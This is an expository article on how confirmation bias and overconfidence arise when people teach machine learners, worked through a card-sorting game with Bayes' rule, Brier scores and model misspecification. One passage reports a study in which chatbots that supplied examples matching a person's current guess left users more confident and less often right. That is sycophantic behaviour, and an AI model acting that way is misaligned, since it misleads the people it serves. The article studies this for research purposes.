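# Confirmation Bias and Overconfidence When People Teach Machine Learners

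## The teacher, the learner and what each expects of the other

Many machine-learning systems learn partly from people. A person (the teacher) may show a robot how to sort objects, correct a program's mistakes or rate a chatbot's answers. The machine (the learner) uses this feedback to revise its estimate of what the teacher wants. Teaching can fail even when the teacher knows the subject well. She may choose examples, or interpret the learner's responses, in a way that favours what she already believes about its progress, which is a form of confirmation bias. The learner may be overconfident, giving its conclusions more probability than its record of being right justifies. Both problems can arise from a mismatch between what the teacher expects of the learner and how the learner represents the task.

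In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) illustrate this with a small card game. Each card has a colour, a fill, a number and a shape, with three possible values for each, so there are 81 cards. Each rule is based on one of these four classes. Cards with one value must go in Bin 1, cards with another must go in Bin 2, and cards with the third may go in either. The values in each class can be assigned in six ways, which makes 24 rules.

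Suppose the teacher's rule is that red cards go in Bin 1, blue cards go in Bin 2 and green cards go in either. She starts by placing a card with three red diamonds in Bin 1. This excludes only the rules under which one of the card's values must go in Bin 2. Each class has two such rules, so 16 rules remain. The learner replies by stating its current belief, perhaps "I'm unsure if the Class is Color."

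Her second card goes in Bin 2. If she picks three blue diamonds with the same fill as before, 9 rules survive. If she picks a blue card that differs from the first card in every class, 12 survive. The near-copy does more work because diamonds, threes and that fill have now turned up in both bins, so no rule can reserve them for one. The session continues, one card and one reply at a time, until the teacher thinks that the learner knows the rule and ends it. If she is wrong, it resumes. (Callaghan and colleagues had people teach a program this way and paid them more for stopping on time.)

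### Four things that can come apart

The true rule is the one the teacher has in mind. The learner's posterior is the set of probabilities it gives the 24 rules after the cards so far. For example, a learner that simply crosses out impossible rules gives each of the 16 rules left after the first card a probability of one sixteenth. The teacher cannot see the posterior, so she forms a belief about it from the replies and from her ideas about how such a machine learns. She uses that belief to decide which card to play next and when to stop. The learner also needs assumptions about the teacher, such as whether she places green cards at random, and whether she picks cards to be helpful or takes whatever is on top of the deck. These assumptions and the list of rules the learner can consider make up its task model.

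Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, use the term teacher-model drift for any gap between the learner's belief and the teacher's model of it. Their example is a household robot that learns to set the table from several family members. One person teaches it where the utensils go on Monday, another corrects the position of the mugs on Thursday, and then the first person returns and teaches the mugs again. Her lesson is correct but teaches the robot almost nothing, because she doesn't know what it learned on Thursday. They also give the learner an estimate of what the teacher believes about it, so that it can choose a statement to correct the teacher's model. With human teachers, that estimate relies on the assumption that people revise their picture of the learner in the way the learner's program does.

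Teachers' estimates of the learner can also drift towards optimism. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) reports simulations in which teachers knew exactly how the learner updated after each example, but not its prior (the probabilities it started from) or which features of the objects it could take into account. When the learner gave no replies, the teachers considerably overestimated how well it was doing. Real teachers usually know even less, since they rarely know how the learner updates.

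Teachers may not even know whether the learner is updating. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, compared when robots actually updated with when their teachers would have perceived an update. Some robots in the studies they reviewed never learned from the interaction, but their scripted movements, gaze and responsiveness were enough to make teachers alter their demonstrations, exaggerate their actions and adjust their timing. Observers in the data that *Grounding Insight* (2026) analysed made a related mistake by equating visible success at the task with learning.

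### Odds, calibration and the Brier score

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise probabilities once the assumptions are in place. Its odds form compares two hypotheses:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the new evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. For example, two of the 24 rules are the "red rule", under which red goes in Bin 1, blue in Bin 2 and green in either, and the "green rule", under which green goes in Bin 1, blue in Bin 2 and red in either. If the learner assumes that the teacher tosses a coin for any card that may go in either bin, a red card lands in Bin 1 with probability 1 under the red rule and 1/2 under the green rule. The likelihood ratio is 2, so even odds become 2 to 1 for the red rule, a probability of two thirds. Five red cards in Bin 1 bring the odds to 32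 to 1, or 97%.

A learner that only eliminates impossible rules could not use those five cards to choose between the two rules, since both rules permit all five. Learners shown the same cards reach different conclusions here only because they assume different things about the teacher.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often one is right. If a learner reports 80% confidence in its leading rule in each of 20 sessions, and that rule is correct in 16, the learner is calibrated at that level. Overconfidence is average stated confidence minus the share of correct answers, when that difference is positive. A learner that reports 90% confidence in each of ten sessions and is right in six has an overconfidence of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. This is a coarser measure than calibration, because too much confidence in some sessions and too little in others can cancel out.

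The Brier score combines confidence and accuracy in one number. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for weather forecasts because forecasters could get better scores under the existing systems by announcing something other than what they believed. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Brier added up the squares for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his score runs from 0 to 2. For a yes-or-no claim, one outcome is enough, which halves the score.

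On the halved scale, the learner above scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 in each of its six correct sessions and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 in each of the other four, for an average of 0.33. If it had reported 60% every time, with the same six successes, its average would have been 0.24. Lower scores are better, so overstating its confidence worsened its score, and understating it would have too.

Calibration alone is a weak achievement, because a forecaster can be calibrated without being able to tell one day from another. In one of Brier's examples it rained on 3 of 10 occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated. Those forecasts would have scored 0.42 on Brier's original scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts, which gave high probabilities of rain on most of the days it rained, scored 0.19. Similarly, a learner that names a rule at random and gives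 it a probability of 1 in 24 is calibrated but shows no ability to tell one rule from another.

All of these measures apply to the teacher too. When she ends a session, she has some degree of confidence that the learner knows the rule, and over many sessions researchers can compare that confidence with how often she was right.

### Where confirmation bias can enter

Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, used the term for seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what a person already believes. He meant a mostly unwitting bias, and he stressed that it also occurs in people who have no stake in the answer. In a teaching session, the bias can affect which examples the teacher picks and how she interprets the learner's replies. The learner may also be biased if its updating favours the rule it currently ranks highest.

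*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) provides the classic evidence on how people pick examples. Wason told 29 psychology students that 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing triples of their own. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. The most common wrong answer was numbers that go up by two, and a student who proposed only triples that fitted this idea, such as 8, 10, 12, would hear "yes" every time. Wason asked the students to announce a rule only once they felt highly confident. Six were right the first time they announced a rule, 22 were wrong, and one never announced anything. The six had tried eight triples on average before their first announcement, compared with fewer than four for the 22, and many of the six students' triples clashed with ideas they had written down earlier.

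Testing a rule with cases that fit it is often reasonable, as Klayman and Ha (1987) showed in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. They called the habit a positive test strategy and distinguished it from the wish to avoid being proved wrong. In one of their examples, an astrophysicist wants to know which stars have planets. To add some numbers, suppose that 100 stars in 1,000 have planets, her hypothesis also picks out 100 stars, and 60 stars are in both groups. She is much more likely to refute the hypothesis with a positive test, because a star it picks has a 40% chance of being a counterexample, while one of the other 900 has about a 4% chance.

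Positive testing, which means checking cases that fit the hypothesis, works when fewer than half of all cases have the property and the hypothesis covers about the right number of cases. Wason's students had a hypothesis that was far too narrow. Every case that fit it also fit the true rule, so no positive test could fail.

The card game is also poorly suited to positive tests. The teacher's rule allows red and green cards in Bin 1, which is 54 of the 81 cards, well over half. Suppose she could quiz a learner that had wrongly learned that every card except ovals may go in Bin 1. Asking about a red or green card, which she expects it to accept, would expose the error one time in three, compared with two times in three for a blue card, which she expects it to reject.

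Unlike Wason's students, the teacher already knows the rule. She is uncertain about the learner, and her feedback has to change the learner's posterior as well as satisfy her. Every legal placement fits her rule, so the nearest equivalent of a positive test is a red or blue card, whose colour the rule reserves for a bin. If she plays only these cards, a learner that only crosses out impossible rules will be left with three colour rules however many she places: the red rule, the green rule, and a rule that reserves red for Bin 1 and green for Bin 2. Only green cards can separate them, and the teacher may never think to play one, because her rule puts no restriction on green.

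Callaghan and colleagues expected teachers to behave much like this, and also to neglect the other classes. They attributed this behavior to the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging by resemblance, and used the term "confirmation bias" only for how a teacher interprets the learner's replies. Nickerson's definition of confirmation bias is broad enough to cover both.

Any inference from the teacher's choices needs caution, because the same choice can support one rule and eliminate another. Nickerson recounts an objection that Wetherick made to Wason's task in 1962. A student who proposes 3, 5, 7 may be seeking support for "increasing by two" or trying to eliminate "ascending even numbers", and the triple is the same either way. The same problem arises with cards. A teacher who puts a red oval in Bin 1 after several red diamonds may be choosing red out of habit. But the oval also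 excludes every rule that reserves ovals for Bin 2, and she may have played it for that reason.

Teachers can also misread the learner's replies. Nickerson describes a common error in which people consider how well the evidence fits their favoured hypothesis but not how well it fits the alternative. *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2025) gives an example from an earlier, three-pile version of the game. The learner says "Reds belong in Pile 1", and the teacher takes it to be certain, although it cannot yet tell whether red or diamonds define the pile. Suppose the learner would make this statement with probability 0.9 if it were certain about red and 0.6 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5, so a teacher who started at even odds should be 60% confident that the learner is certain. A teacher who considers only the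 0.9 will want to stop teaching. The paper's proposed remedy is to have the learner begin its statements with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if".

Even so, a teacher who misreads that reply is not necessarily biased. If she expects machines to state only what they are sure of, her conclusion follows logically, and her mistake is that expectation.

### Correct updating in a wrong task model

The same is true of the learner. Five red cards in Bin 1 had brought the odds to 32 to 1 for the red rule over the green rule. If the teacher then places three green cards in Bin 1, each one halves the odds, because the green rule requires that placement and the red rule gives it an even chance. By Bayes' rule, the odds fall to 4 to 1, or an 80% probability for the red rule. A learner would show confirmation bias in the updating itself if it ignored two of the three green cards because they counted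 against its leading rule, and so stopped at 16 to 1, or 94%.

Now suppose that the green rule is true, and that the teacher puts every red card in Bin 1 because she likes tidy bins. She has played five red cards and a few blue ones, but no green ones yet. The learner assumes that she tosses a coin for red cards, multiplies the odds correctly and reports 97% for the red rule. Its assumption about how the feedback came about is false, which is one kind of misspecification, though its arithmetic and the weight it gave each card are correct. A single red card in Bin 2 would have refuted the red rule, and the teacher was free to play one.

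A calibrated learner that reports 97% will still be wrong three times in a hundred, so a single failure like this doesn't show overconfidence. But suppose there are many sessions with equally tidy teachers, and the red rule is true in half of them and the green rule in the other half. The cards look alike in both kinds of session, so the learner reports 97% for the red rule every time and is right half the time. Its overconfidence is 0.47, and its Brier score is also 0.47, compared with 0.25 for a learner that reported 50%.

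The other kind of misspecification is a missing hypothesis. One of the learners Huang and colleagues simulated had to sort objects into bins but lacked a feature on which the correct sorting depended. It applied Bayes' rule to each demonstration, but no number of demonstrations could teach it the task, because the right answer was not among its hypotheses.

So a confident error alone is not enough to identify its cause. To attribute it to biased updating, a study has to specify the learner's prior and its assumptions about the teacher, compute the posterior they imply for the same sequence of cards, and show that the learner's actual posterior gives more weight to the rule it already favoured. Researchers have to plan this comparison in advance.

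## Theory: how a learner becomes certain of the wrong rule

The tidy teacher's learner became 97% certain of a false rule because it was wrong about how she placed her cards. Being wrong about which cards she picks can cause the same error, and a missing hypothesis can make the learner even more certain.

### A teacher who shows only red cards

Under the teacher's rule, Bin 1 accepts red and green cards. Suppose the learner only has to work out which cards Bin 1 accepts, and gives even odds to two possibilities, "red only" and "red or green". The teacher puts five red cards in Bin 1, one at a time, returning each to the deck before picking the next.

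The learner assumes that the teacher draws at random, with equal probability, from all the cards Bin 1 accepts. If Bin 1 accepts only red, each of the 27 red cards has a 1/27 chance of being drawn. If it accepts red or green, each card has a 1/54 chance. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2 per red card, and five red cards give odds of 32 to 1, or 97%, for the false rule "red only". The learner treats the absence of green cards as evidence. This is correct under its assumption, because five random draws from an equal mix of red and green would all be red just once in 32 times.

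But this teacher shows red cards because red is what comes to mind when she thinks of Bin 1, and she would have shown the same five cards under either rule. A learner that accounted for this would give each card a probability of 1/27 under both rules. The likelihood ratio would be 1, so the learner would stay at 50%, which correctly reflects that the five cards gave it no information about green cards.

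*A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) calls the learner's assumption strong sampling. In weak sampling, the teacher picks any object at random and then says whether it belongs. For example, someone who has the word "cat" in mind either points at a random cat (strong) or points at a random object, such as a desk, and says "no" (weak). Under weak sampling, each of the five red cards would have had a 1/81 chance of being picked whichever rule was true, so the learner would again have stayed at 50%. Strong sampling favours small categories, and a learner learns faster by assuming strong sampling when that assumption is correct. The learner's 97% confidence would have been justified if the teacher had really been drawing evenly.

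### Expecting a helpful teacher

Teachers usually pick examples to help, and a learner can take that into account too. Shafto and colleagues model a helpful teacher with this formula:

P_teacher(example | rule) ∝ P_learner(rule | example)^α

The teacher favours examples that would make the learner give the true rule a high probability. The exponent α sets how strongly she favours them. When α is 0, she picks any valid example at random, and as α grows, she increasingly picks only the best ones. Shafto and colleagues set it to 1 throughout. The learner then applies Bayes' rule, using the teacher's probabilities as likelihoods. Because the teacher's and learner's behaviour depend on each other, Shafto and colleagues start with a teacher who samples at random and solve the equations by repeatedly substituting one into the other.

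In one round of this reasoning, a learner that assumes strong sampling gives "red or green" a probability of 1/3 after a red card and 1 after a green card. A helpful teacher whose bin accepts both colours should therefore show green three times as often as red. She would show red only a quarter of the time, while a teacher whose bin accepts only red would always show red. For a learner that expects this help, each red card has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of "red only". If the learner treats each card as a fresh choice, five red cards give the false rule odds of 1,024 to 1, or a probability of 99.9%. Another round of substitution raises the ratio to 6, the next to 8, and so on without limit. A learner that repeated the reasoning indefinitely would be certain of "red only" after one red card.

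A teacher who plays red out of habit therefore does more damage the more helpful the learner thinks she is. Shafto and colleagues let the teacher choose less strictly, because always picking the single best example is ideal only if she knows the learner's hypotheses, prior and likelihoods exactly. Choosing less strictly does not protect the learner here, since the ratio of 4 already accounts for it.

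People teach and learn roughly as the model predicts. In one experiment, 18 students taught the position of a rectangle by marking two points inside or outside it. Adjusted for area, 87% of their inside points were in the corners, and 97% of their outside points were close to the boundary. When both points were inside, other students who believed that a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the points near the corners, while students who had picked the points themselves did not.

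A second experiment tested what happens when a learner is wrong about how the examples were chosen. Each of 84 people saw three lines of different lengths and judged which other lines belonged to the same category. Some people saw randomly selected lines, and others saw lines that a person had picked to teach the category. Independently of this, the experimenters told people in half the conditions that a teacher had chosen the lines, and people in the other half that the choice was random. People who saw random lines but believed that a teacher had chosen them generalised most narrowly. This was partly because the random lines tended to cover a smaller range, but people who saw random lines and knew they were random generalised more widely. The false belief therefore also narrowed people's conclusions, much as the false assumption narrows the learner's rule to red.

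Examples can also mislead a learner when someone picks them to match what it already believes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) analyses this with a person as the learner and a chatbot supplying the examples. The person states a hypothesis, choosing each one with the probability she assigns to it. The chatbot responds with an example drawn from that hypothesis, and she updates her beliefs as though the example came from the world. Batista and Griffiths proved that her beliefs do not change on average.

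At even odds, the card learner names "red only" half the time and gets a red card. Otherwise it names "red or green" and gets a red or a green card with equal chance. Red therefore comes up three times in four and raises the learner's confidence in "red only" to 67%, while green comes up one time in four and lowers it to zero. The average confidence is still 50%, whatever Bin 1 really accepts. But if the examples keep coming from the same hypothesis, an individual learner becomes steadily more certain of it. A teacher who answered a machine's every reply with a card that fitted it would have this effect, even if neither of them weighed evidence in a biased way.

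Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of Wason's number task in which the true rule was three even numbers. When the chatbot showed random even sequences, 29.5% of people found the rule. When it showed sequences that fitted their current guess, 8.4% did, and when it had no instructions about which sequences to pick, 5.9% did. When it showed sequences chosen to contradict their guess, 14.1% did, which was not a statistically significant difference from 8.4%. This fits the analysis, because the learner needs examples that do not depend on its guess. The uninstructed chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one told to be agreeable.

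### Literal and pedagogic teachers

A designer who does not know how a person will teach must still build an assumption about it into the learner. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares the two ways this assumption can be wrong. The literal human simply pursues her objective, and the literal robot assumes that she does. The pedagogic human acts to inform a literal robot, and the pedagogic robot assumes that she does.

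In their illustration, a robot watches a person walk to a goal and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal human is as likely to take the pavement as the grass, whereas a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. When the person takes the pavement, the pedagogic robot, which assumes she is teaching, is more certain than the literal robot that grass is forbidden, and too certain if she was just walking to the goal.

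They proved that the pairs have a fixed ranking in any game where the human and the robot share the same payoff:

pedagogic human, pedagogic robot ≥ pedagogic human, literal robot ≥ literal human, literal robot ≥ literal human, pedagogic robot

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

- The pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to the pedagogic human, so no other robot does better with her.
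- The pedagogic human, again by definition, does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does.
- The literal robot is the best response to the literal human, so the pedagogic robot cannot beat it there.

In a small worked example with the cards, each rule is true half the time and the teacher shows one card. The literal teacher is equally likely to show any card Bin 1 accepts. The pedagogic teacher shows green three times in four if Bin 1 accepts it. The payoff is the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

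| Teacher | Learner | Belief in "red only" after a red card | How often that is right | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 80% | 80% | 0.100 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 67% | 80% | 0.111 |
| Literal | Literal | 67% | 67% | 0.167 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 80% | 67% | 0.180 |

Wrongly assuming that the human is literal is the safer error because it makes the learner too cautious. If the human was trying to teach, her examples are more informative than the learner assumes, and it is right more often than its confidence implies. Wrongly assuming that a literal human is trying to teach makes the learner overconfident, because it infers a message from choices that were not meant to convey one.

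In this example, the pedagogic learner does 0.011 better than the literal one with pedagogic teachers and 0.013 worse with literal teachers. It therefore does better on average if more than about 55% of teachers are pedagogic, so the ranking does not establish that a literal learner is always the better choice. Neither assumption fits the teacher who always plays red. After one card from her, the two rules are still equally likely, so the literal learner is overconfident by 17 percentage points and the pedagogic learner by 30.

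Milli and Dragan then tried both robots on demonstrations from 60 people, which Mark Ho and colleagues had collected earlier. The participants moved through small grid worlds with a goal and tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a points penalty, and the robot had to infer which colours were safe from eight possible combinations. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. The others knew a learner would watch them, and they also received the points the learner earned.

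As the theory predicted, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. But the theory also predicted that the pedagogic robot would do better than the literal robot when people were trying to teach, and it did slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot did do better in simulations where the humans behaved exactly as the pedagogic model specified, so the discrepancy had to come from how the real people behaved.

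Part of the explanation is that not everyone who is asked to teach does so. The pedagogic model described only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways, which affected the literal robot less.

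Milli and Dragan also gave the pedagogic robot a mixture of the two models, which predicted people's behaviour much better, but the robot's inferences did not improve. They proved that a model can predict behaviour better and still lead to worse inferences about its cause. In their example of nine observations, one model makes the behaviour four times as likely as another does, but gives the true causes a joint probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 under the other. The red-only teacher is an extreme case because, under strong sampling, the false rule "red only" predicts the colour of her next card perfectly.

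### When the true rule is missing

Now suppose the learner is right about how the teacher picks cards, but her rule is not on its list. For example, she may be sorting by colour and shape together, while each of the learner's rules uses a single class. A learner that tolerated no errors would soon eliminate every rule on the list, because none fits everything she does. This learner, however, assumes that she misplaces 10% of cards.

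After 40 placements, a learner is still considering two rules, both of them wrong. Rule X fits 24 of the placements and rule Y fits 20. Each placement has a probability of 0.9 under a rule that fits it and 0.1 under a rule that doesn't, so each extra fit multiplies the odds by 9. X has four more fits than Y, so a learner that starts with even odds ends with odds of 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, in favor of X, which is a probability of 99.98%.

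The learner correctly infers that X fits better than Y, but wrongly concludes that X is the teacher's rule. It therefore expects X to match 90% of her placements, when X has matched 60%. This makes it overconfident by 0.3 on every card, in addition to being nearly certain of the wrong rule.

Much of this certainty comes from the assumed error rate. If the learner had assumed 40% errors, which is how often X actually fails, each extra fit would have multiplied the odds by only 1.5. The odds for X would have been about 5 to 1, or 84%. The learner could have found the problem by checking X against its own assumption. With 10% errors, it should expect about 4 misfits in 40 placements, and the chance of 16 or more is below one in a million. Bayes' rule does not include this check, because it only divides probability among the hypotheses on the list. (Some robots make a similar check by estimating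 whether any of their hypotheses can explain a person's correction.)

No check of this kind would catch the red-only error. A learner that assumes strong sampling and believes "red only" expects to see only red cards, and it does. To discover its mistake, it would have to query a green card or have independent evidence of how the teacher chooses cards.

When the model is correct, the posterior closes in on the true value as data accumulate. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when the model is incorrect, the posterior becomes confined, under certain conditions, to a set he called the asymptotic carrier. This set depends on the model, the possibilities the prior allows and the process that generates the data. It may contain several points, and the posterior may never settle among them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification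 in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed for a much wider range of models that the posterior concentrates near the points with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence is the average amount by which the log probability of the data under the true process exceeds that under a hypothesis.

For rules X and Y, the gap in divergence is one tenth of ln 9, or about 0.22 per card, as long as the same fractions of placements keep fitting. Each card multiplies the odds for X by about 1.25 on average. In the red-only case, the divergence is zero for "red only" and ln 2 for the true rule. Because the teacher's habit matches what the false rule predicts, the posterior concentrates on that rule as reliably as it would on the true one if the learner's assumptions were correct.

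### A teacher who is wrong about the learner

The mismatch can also be on the teacher's side. In *Interactive Optimal Teaching with Unknown Learners*, Melo, Guerra and Lopes (2018) calculated how much less effective teaching becomes when the teacher is wrong about where the learner starts. In their setting a program teaches a person, but the algebra is the same when a person teaches a program.

The learner has to estimate a single number, such as the average rent in a city. It starts with a guess μ₀ that has a weight (precision) of τ₀, and each example x has a weight of τ. Its estimate after the first example is the weighted average:

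μ₁ = (τ₀μ₀ + τx) / (τ₀ + τ)

A teacher who knows μ₀ and τ₀ can bring the learner's estimate to the true value with one example that overshoots by the right amount. Suppose the true average rent is $1,000, the learner's initial guess is $600, and that guess carries as much weight as one example. The teacher shows it a rent of $1,400, and its estimate becomes the average of the two, $1,000. From then on, she shows $1,000 every time to keep it there.

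If the learner actually started at $800, the same example takes it to $1,100. The teacher, who believes she has finished, goes on showing $1,000. After n examples, the error is $200/(n + 1), so it takes 19 examples to bring it down to $10. A teacher who knew the starting point would have needed one example to remove the error. Melo and colleagues found the same 1/n rate when the teacher was wrong about the weight τ₀, or about both values. The learner also reached the right answer only in the limit when its updating algorithm differed from the one the teacher assumed.

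Some of these mistakes can matter more than others. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, a 2020 paper on machine teaching, reports that the teacher needs a good estimate of the learning rate (how far the learner moves with each example) much more than a good estimate of where the learner starts.

Melo and colleagues propose that the teacher interleave her examples with tests. Before each example, she asks the learner for its current estimate, then chooses the example to correct the error she sees. The learner's answers may be noisy. In one simulation, this teacher needed 4 examples to reach the accuracy that a teacher who never asked reached after 20.

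They also tested the method on 62 engineering students, who guessed the average rent in an unnamed American city from example rents. For one group, a program adjusted the examples after every guess. For another, the program estimated each student's starting point from the first three guesses and ignored the rest. A third group got random examples. The first group's guesses were significantly more accurate than either other group's after 8 rounds and after 30. The second group's results were closer to the third group's than to the first's. All three groups could learn the answer within 30 rounds, so the benefit of using every guess was faster learning.

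### Whether more data cures the problem

These errors come from small samples and will disappear with more teaching if the truth is among the learner's hypotheses and further examples continue to favor it. In the rent example, the learner that started at $800 had only a wrong starting point to overcome, and every further example of $1,000 reduced the influence of that starting point.

More examples of the same misleading kind make the learner more certain of the false rule. After ten red cards, the odds in favor of that rule are 1,024 to 1, up from 32 to 1 after five. If rules X and Y keep fitting the same proportions of placements, the odds in favor of X reach about 43 million to 1 after 80 placements, while the learner's accuracy stays at 60% throughout.

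The first green card in Bin 1 would refute "red only" outright, which even a thousand red cards could not do. A learner that allows for mistakes is harder to correct. Suppose it expects 90% red and 10% green cards in Bin 1 under "red only", and half of each under "red or green". Each red card then multiplies the odds for "red only" by 1.8, and each green card divides them by 5. If 30 of 100 cards are green, the learner ends up more than 1,000 to 1 in favour of "red or green", the true rule. If only 20 are green, it ends up about 2.8 million to 1 in favour of "red only". More data makes the learner more certain of the wrong rule when less than about 27% of the cards are green, and more certain of the true rule when the share is higher.

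*Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar threshold. The learner watches the results an expert gets and assumes the expert always takes the best action. If the expert makes occasional mistakes, the truth usually remains the best fit, and the learner still finds it, but more slowly. If the expert deliberately misleads often enough, the learner ends up "confidently wrong".

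Even small errors in the task model can be harmful. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) gives an example in which several hypotheses tie for the smallest divergence, whatever the size of the misspecification. In this example, an arbitrarily small misspecification changes where the agent's beliefs concentrate in the long run.

When two rules are tied, more data can also make the learner certain of one without any reason to prefer it. Suppose that X and Y each fit half of all placements and never the same ones, so that neither has an advantage. After 100 placements, there is a 92% probability that chance has put one of them ahead by at least two fits, which is enough to make the learner about 99% sure of it. After 10,000 placements, the probability is over 99%, and each rule is equally likely to be the one the learner favours. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad,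 and the ugly*, found this behaviour in Bayesian methods that biologists use to reconstruct evolutionary trees. When the competing models were equally wrong, large datasets led the method to support one of them "with full force".

One proposed repair is to make the learner give its evidence less weight. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, studied regression problems in which the model wrongly assumed equal noise everywhere. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to ever more complicated models. They proposed raising the likelihood to a power. A power below 1 slows the updating, whereas counting the same data twice amounts to using a power of 2. With a power of 1/4, the 40 placements would give X odds of 9 to 1 instead of 6,561 to 1. But a fixed power only delays the false certainty, because 160 placements in the same proportions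 would bring the odds back to 6,561 to 1.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose instead that the learner should treat the expert's behavior as uncertain and infer it along with everything else. The exact calculation is usually intractable, so they approximate it, but it is simple for the cards. Suppose the learner assigns a 10% chance that the teacher shows only red cards whatever the rule, and a 90% chance that she draws evenly. A long run of red cards then supports "red only", but it also supports the possibility that she always shows red. The learner's confidence in "red only" therefore cannot exceed 91%, however many red cards she shows. If it had given the two kinds of teacher equal chances, the limit would be 67%.

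## Theory: how misread feedback makes a false belief permanent and hard to detect

A learner that reads every card correctly can still become certain of a false rule if its assumptions are wrong. A person can also go wrong by misreading evidence, mainly evidence that contradicts what she already thinks. Rabin and Schrag (1999) modeled this misreading in *First Impressions Matter* and worked out how confident such a person becomes and how often she is right.

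### When contrary signals look favourable

In the model, a believer starts out considering two hypotheses equally likely, then receives a series of independent signals, each of which points to the true hypothesis with probability θ. When she favours neither hypothesis, she reads every signal correctly. When she favours one, she still reads signals that support it correctly, but she misreads each contrary signal as supportive with probability q. She doesn't know she is misreading signals, so she applies Bayes' rule to them as she perceived them.

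Suppose the teacher has stopped playing cards and is questioning the learner to find out whether it has learned her rule. Each reply points to the truth 60% of the time, and she misreads half of the replies that contradict her current view. She hears six replies and interprets all six as evidence that the learner has learned the rule. She calculates that each reply multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so she ends at odds of 11.4 to 1, or 92% confidence that it has.

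Only the first reply should get that weight, because she had no leaning when she heard it. After that, a reply would seem favourable with probability 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 if the learner had the rule, and 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7 if it did not. Each of the last five replies should therefore multiply the odds by only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. The final odds are 2.9 to 1, so she should be 75% confident that the learner has the rule.

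The order of the replies matters too. Suppose she counts three favourable replies and two unfavourable ones, and so believes her view is 60% likely to be right. If the favourable ones came first, the warranted figure is 47%, because she may have misread the second and third replies, whereas the two unfavourable ones went against her bias and must be genuine. If the unfavourable ones came first, the warranted figure is 66%, because she was leaning the other way and may have misread a favourable reply as unfavourable. Someone who has only just changed her mind can therefore be underconfident. Rabin and Schrag proved that believers are still overconfident on average over all the orders that could have produced the tally, since a believer has usually spent most of her time leaning towards the view she holds now.

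More replies may not help her. Suppose the learner doesn't have the rule, but the teacher has come to think it does. Seven replies in ten now seem favourable to her, so her confidence tends to grow, although most of the replies contradict her. This happens whenever (1 − θ) + qθ is greater than 1/2, which is the same as

q > 1 − 1/(2θ)

When replies are 60% accurate, she may become certain of the false hypothesis, even with unlimited replies, if she misreads more than one in six of the contrary ones. When replies are 90% accurate, the threshold is four in nine. Below the threshold, she eventually gives up any false belief and becomes certain of the truth. If she misreads half of the contrary replies, the chance that she becomes certain of the false hypothesis is 34% when replies are 60% accurate, 13% when they are 75% accurate and 2% when they are 90% accurate.

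In the 60% case, she always ends up certain but is right only 66% of the time, an overconfidence of 0.34. Her initial expectations matter a lot. If she starts out 60% confident that the learner has the rule when it does not, the chance that she ends up certain it does rises from 34% to 72%.

It is sometimes reasonable to interpret an ambiguous answer using what one already believes. In Rabin and Schrag's example, a schoolteacher marking an unclear exam answer can justifiably take the pupil's record into account. But it is a mistake to then treat the mark as fresh evidence of the pupil's ability, because that counts the record twice.

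They also describe a 1983 experiment by Darley and Gross in which 70 undergraduates judged a nine-year-old girl's schoolwork. Students who saw her in a well-off neighbourhood put her reading at grade 4.29 on average, and those who saw her in a poor one put it at 3.90. Other students saw one of the two neighbourhoods and also watched a video, the same for everyone, of her answering questions with mixed success. Their average estimates were 4.67 for the well-off neighbourhood and 3.71 for the poor one, a gap more than twice as large as among students who hadn't watched the video.

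### Staying with an inferior option

In Rabin and Schrag's model, a person keeps receiving signals whatever she believes. Someone who has to choose between options may learn only about the ones she picks, so a false belief can also keep her from seeing the evidence against it. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses this situation for a user whose choices an AI system observes.

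Applying the model to a teacher who reads a learner's replies is an inference. The model fits a teacher who knows several ways to explain her rule and keeps using the one that seems to work. But her explanations change the learner, whereas the rewards from the model's options stay the same however often the user picks them.

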